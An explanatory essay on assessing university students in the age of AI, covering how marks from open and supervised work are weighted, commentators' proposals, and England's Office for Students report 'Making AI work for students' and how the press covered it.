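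Allowing AI in open work and adding a supervised exam is more honest than banning AI from work that nobody supervises, because the ban mostly restrains students who obey it. But how universities combine the marks matters a great deal. Suppose each kind counts for half. If Tom gets 90 for his open work and 30 in the supervised exam, his average is 60, the same as that of a student who gets 60 in both. Anyone who saw only the average would miss the most important difference between them, which is that Tom did much worse in the supervised exam. A university could report the two marks separately, or require students to pass the supervised part.

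telescoper (2026), in *Universities and AI*, a blog post by an academic at Maynooth University in Ireland, goes further and proposes that no unsupervised coursework should count towards progression or the final degree result. Tom would then get 30. This would protect the degree from borrowed competence, but it would also remove any reward for a long project that doesn't fit in an exam room, and students might put less work into it. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework or returning to traditional exams.

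The two tracks also leave a gap. Open work is meant to show how well a student performs with AI, but nobody sees who did it. If Tom's sister did his assignment with a chatbot, his mark may measure her performance instead of his. Someone has to watch Tom work with AI to find out how well he does it, as Canva's interviewers do. Sydney's rules allow a supervised test with AI, but a closed lane that excludes AI does not.

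### What England's regulator said

The Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, published *Making AI work for students* on November 11, 2026, with Advance HE, a charity that promotes good teaching and governance in universities. The report draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff between June and September. It warns that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge and skills being tested. It also says that AI detectors are not consistently reliable, and that universities usually can't prove whether a student followed their AI policy.

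The report's main recommendation on assessment is that secure approaches designed to keep students from using AI "will often be the most effective", because they give a high degree of confidence that students are showing their own knowledge. Its examples of assessments in controlled settings are closed-book exams and presentations. The report says realistic tasks in which students use AI responsibly "will often be positive" too, but need careful design to remain valid and reliable.

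Press coverage made this sound stricter. The Guardian, as quoted by Rust, said universities "should return to traditional exams and in-person presentations". Luckhurst (2026), in *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’*, wrote more cautiously that the regulator was urging universities to consider doing so. telescoper attributes to the report the view that AI has made it "close to impossible" to assess unsupervised work reliably, but Rust says the phrase came from a single respondent.

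McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, explains that the research consisted of round tables, workshops and interviews. It is good evidence of what worries staff and students, but it can't show how many students pass without understanding their subject, or how much more valid a university's marks would become if it moved to exams. McVitty finds the conclusions hard to dispute but thinks universities need more help carrying them out, since most have little money for it.

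The Office for Students (OfS) has not ordered universities to drop coursework. In the earlier *Embracing innovation in higher education*, it said it would focus on principles and outcomes instead of prescribing particular uses of AI. Fleming, its director of strategy and delivery, and Harrison-Graves still warn that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation. In its new guidance, the OfS also expects universities to make sure students learn to use AI, both in general and in their own subject. A university that moved all its assessment into closed exam halls would have better evidence of what its students know, but no evidence of whether it had taught them to use AI.
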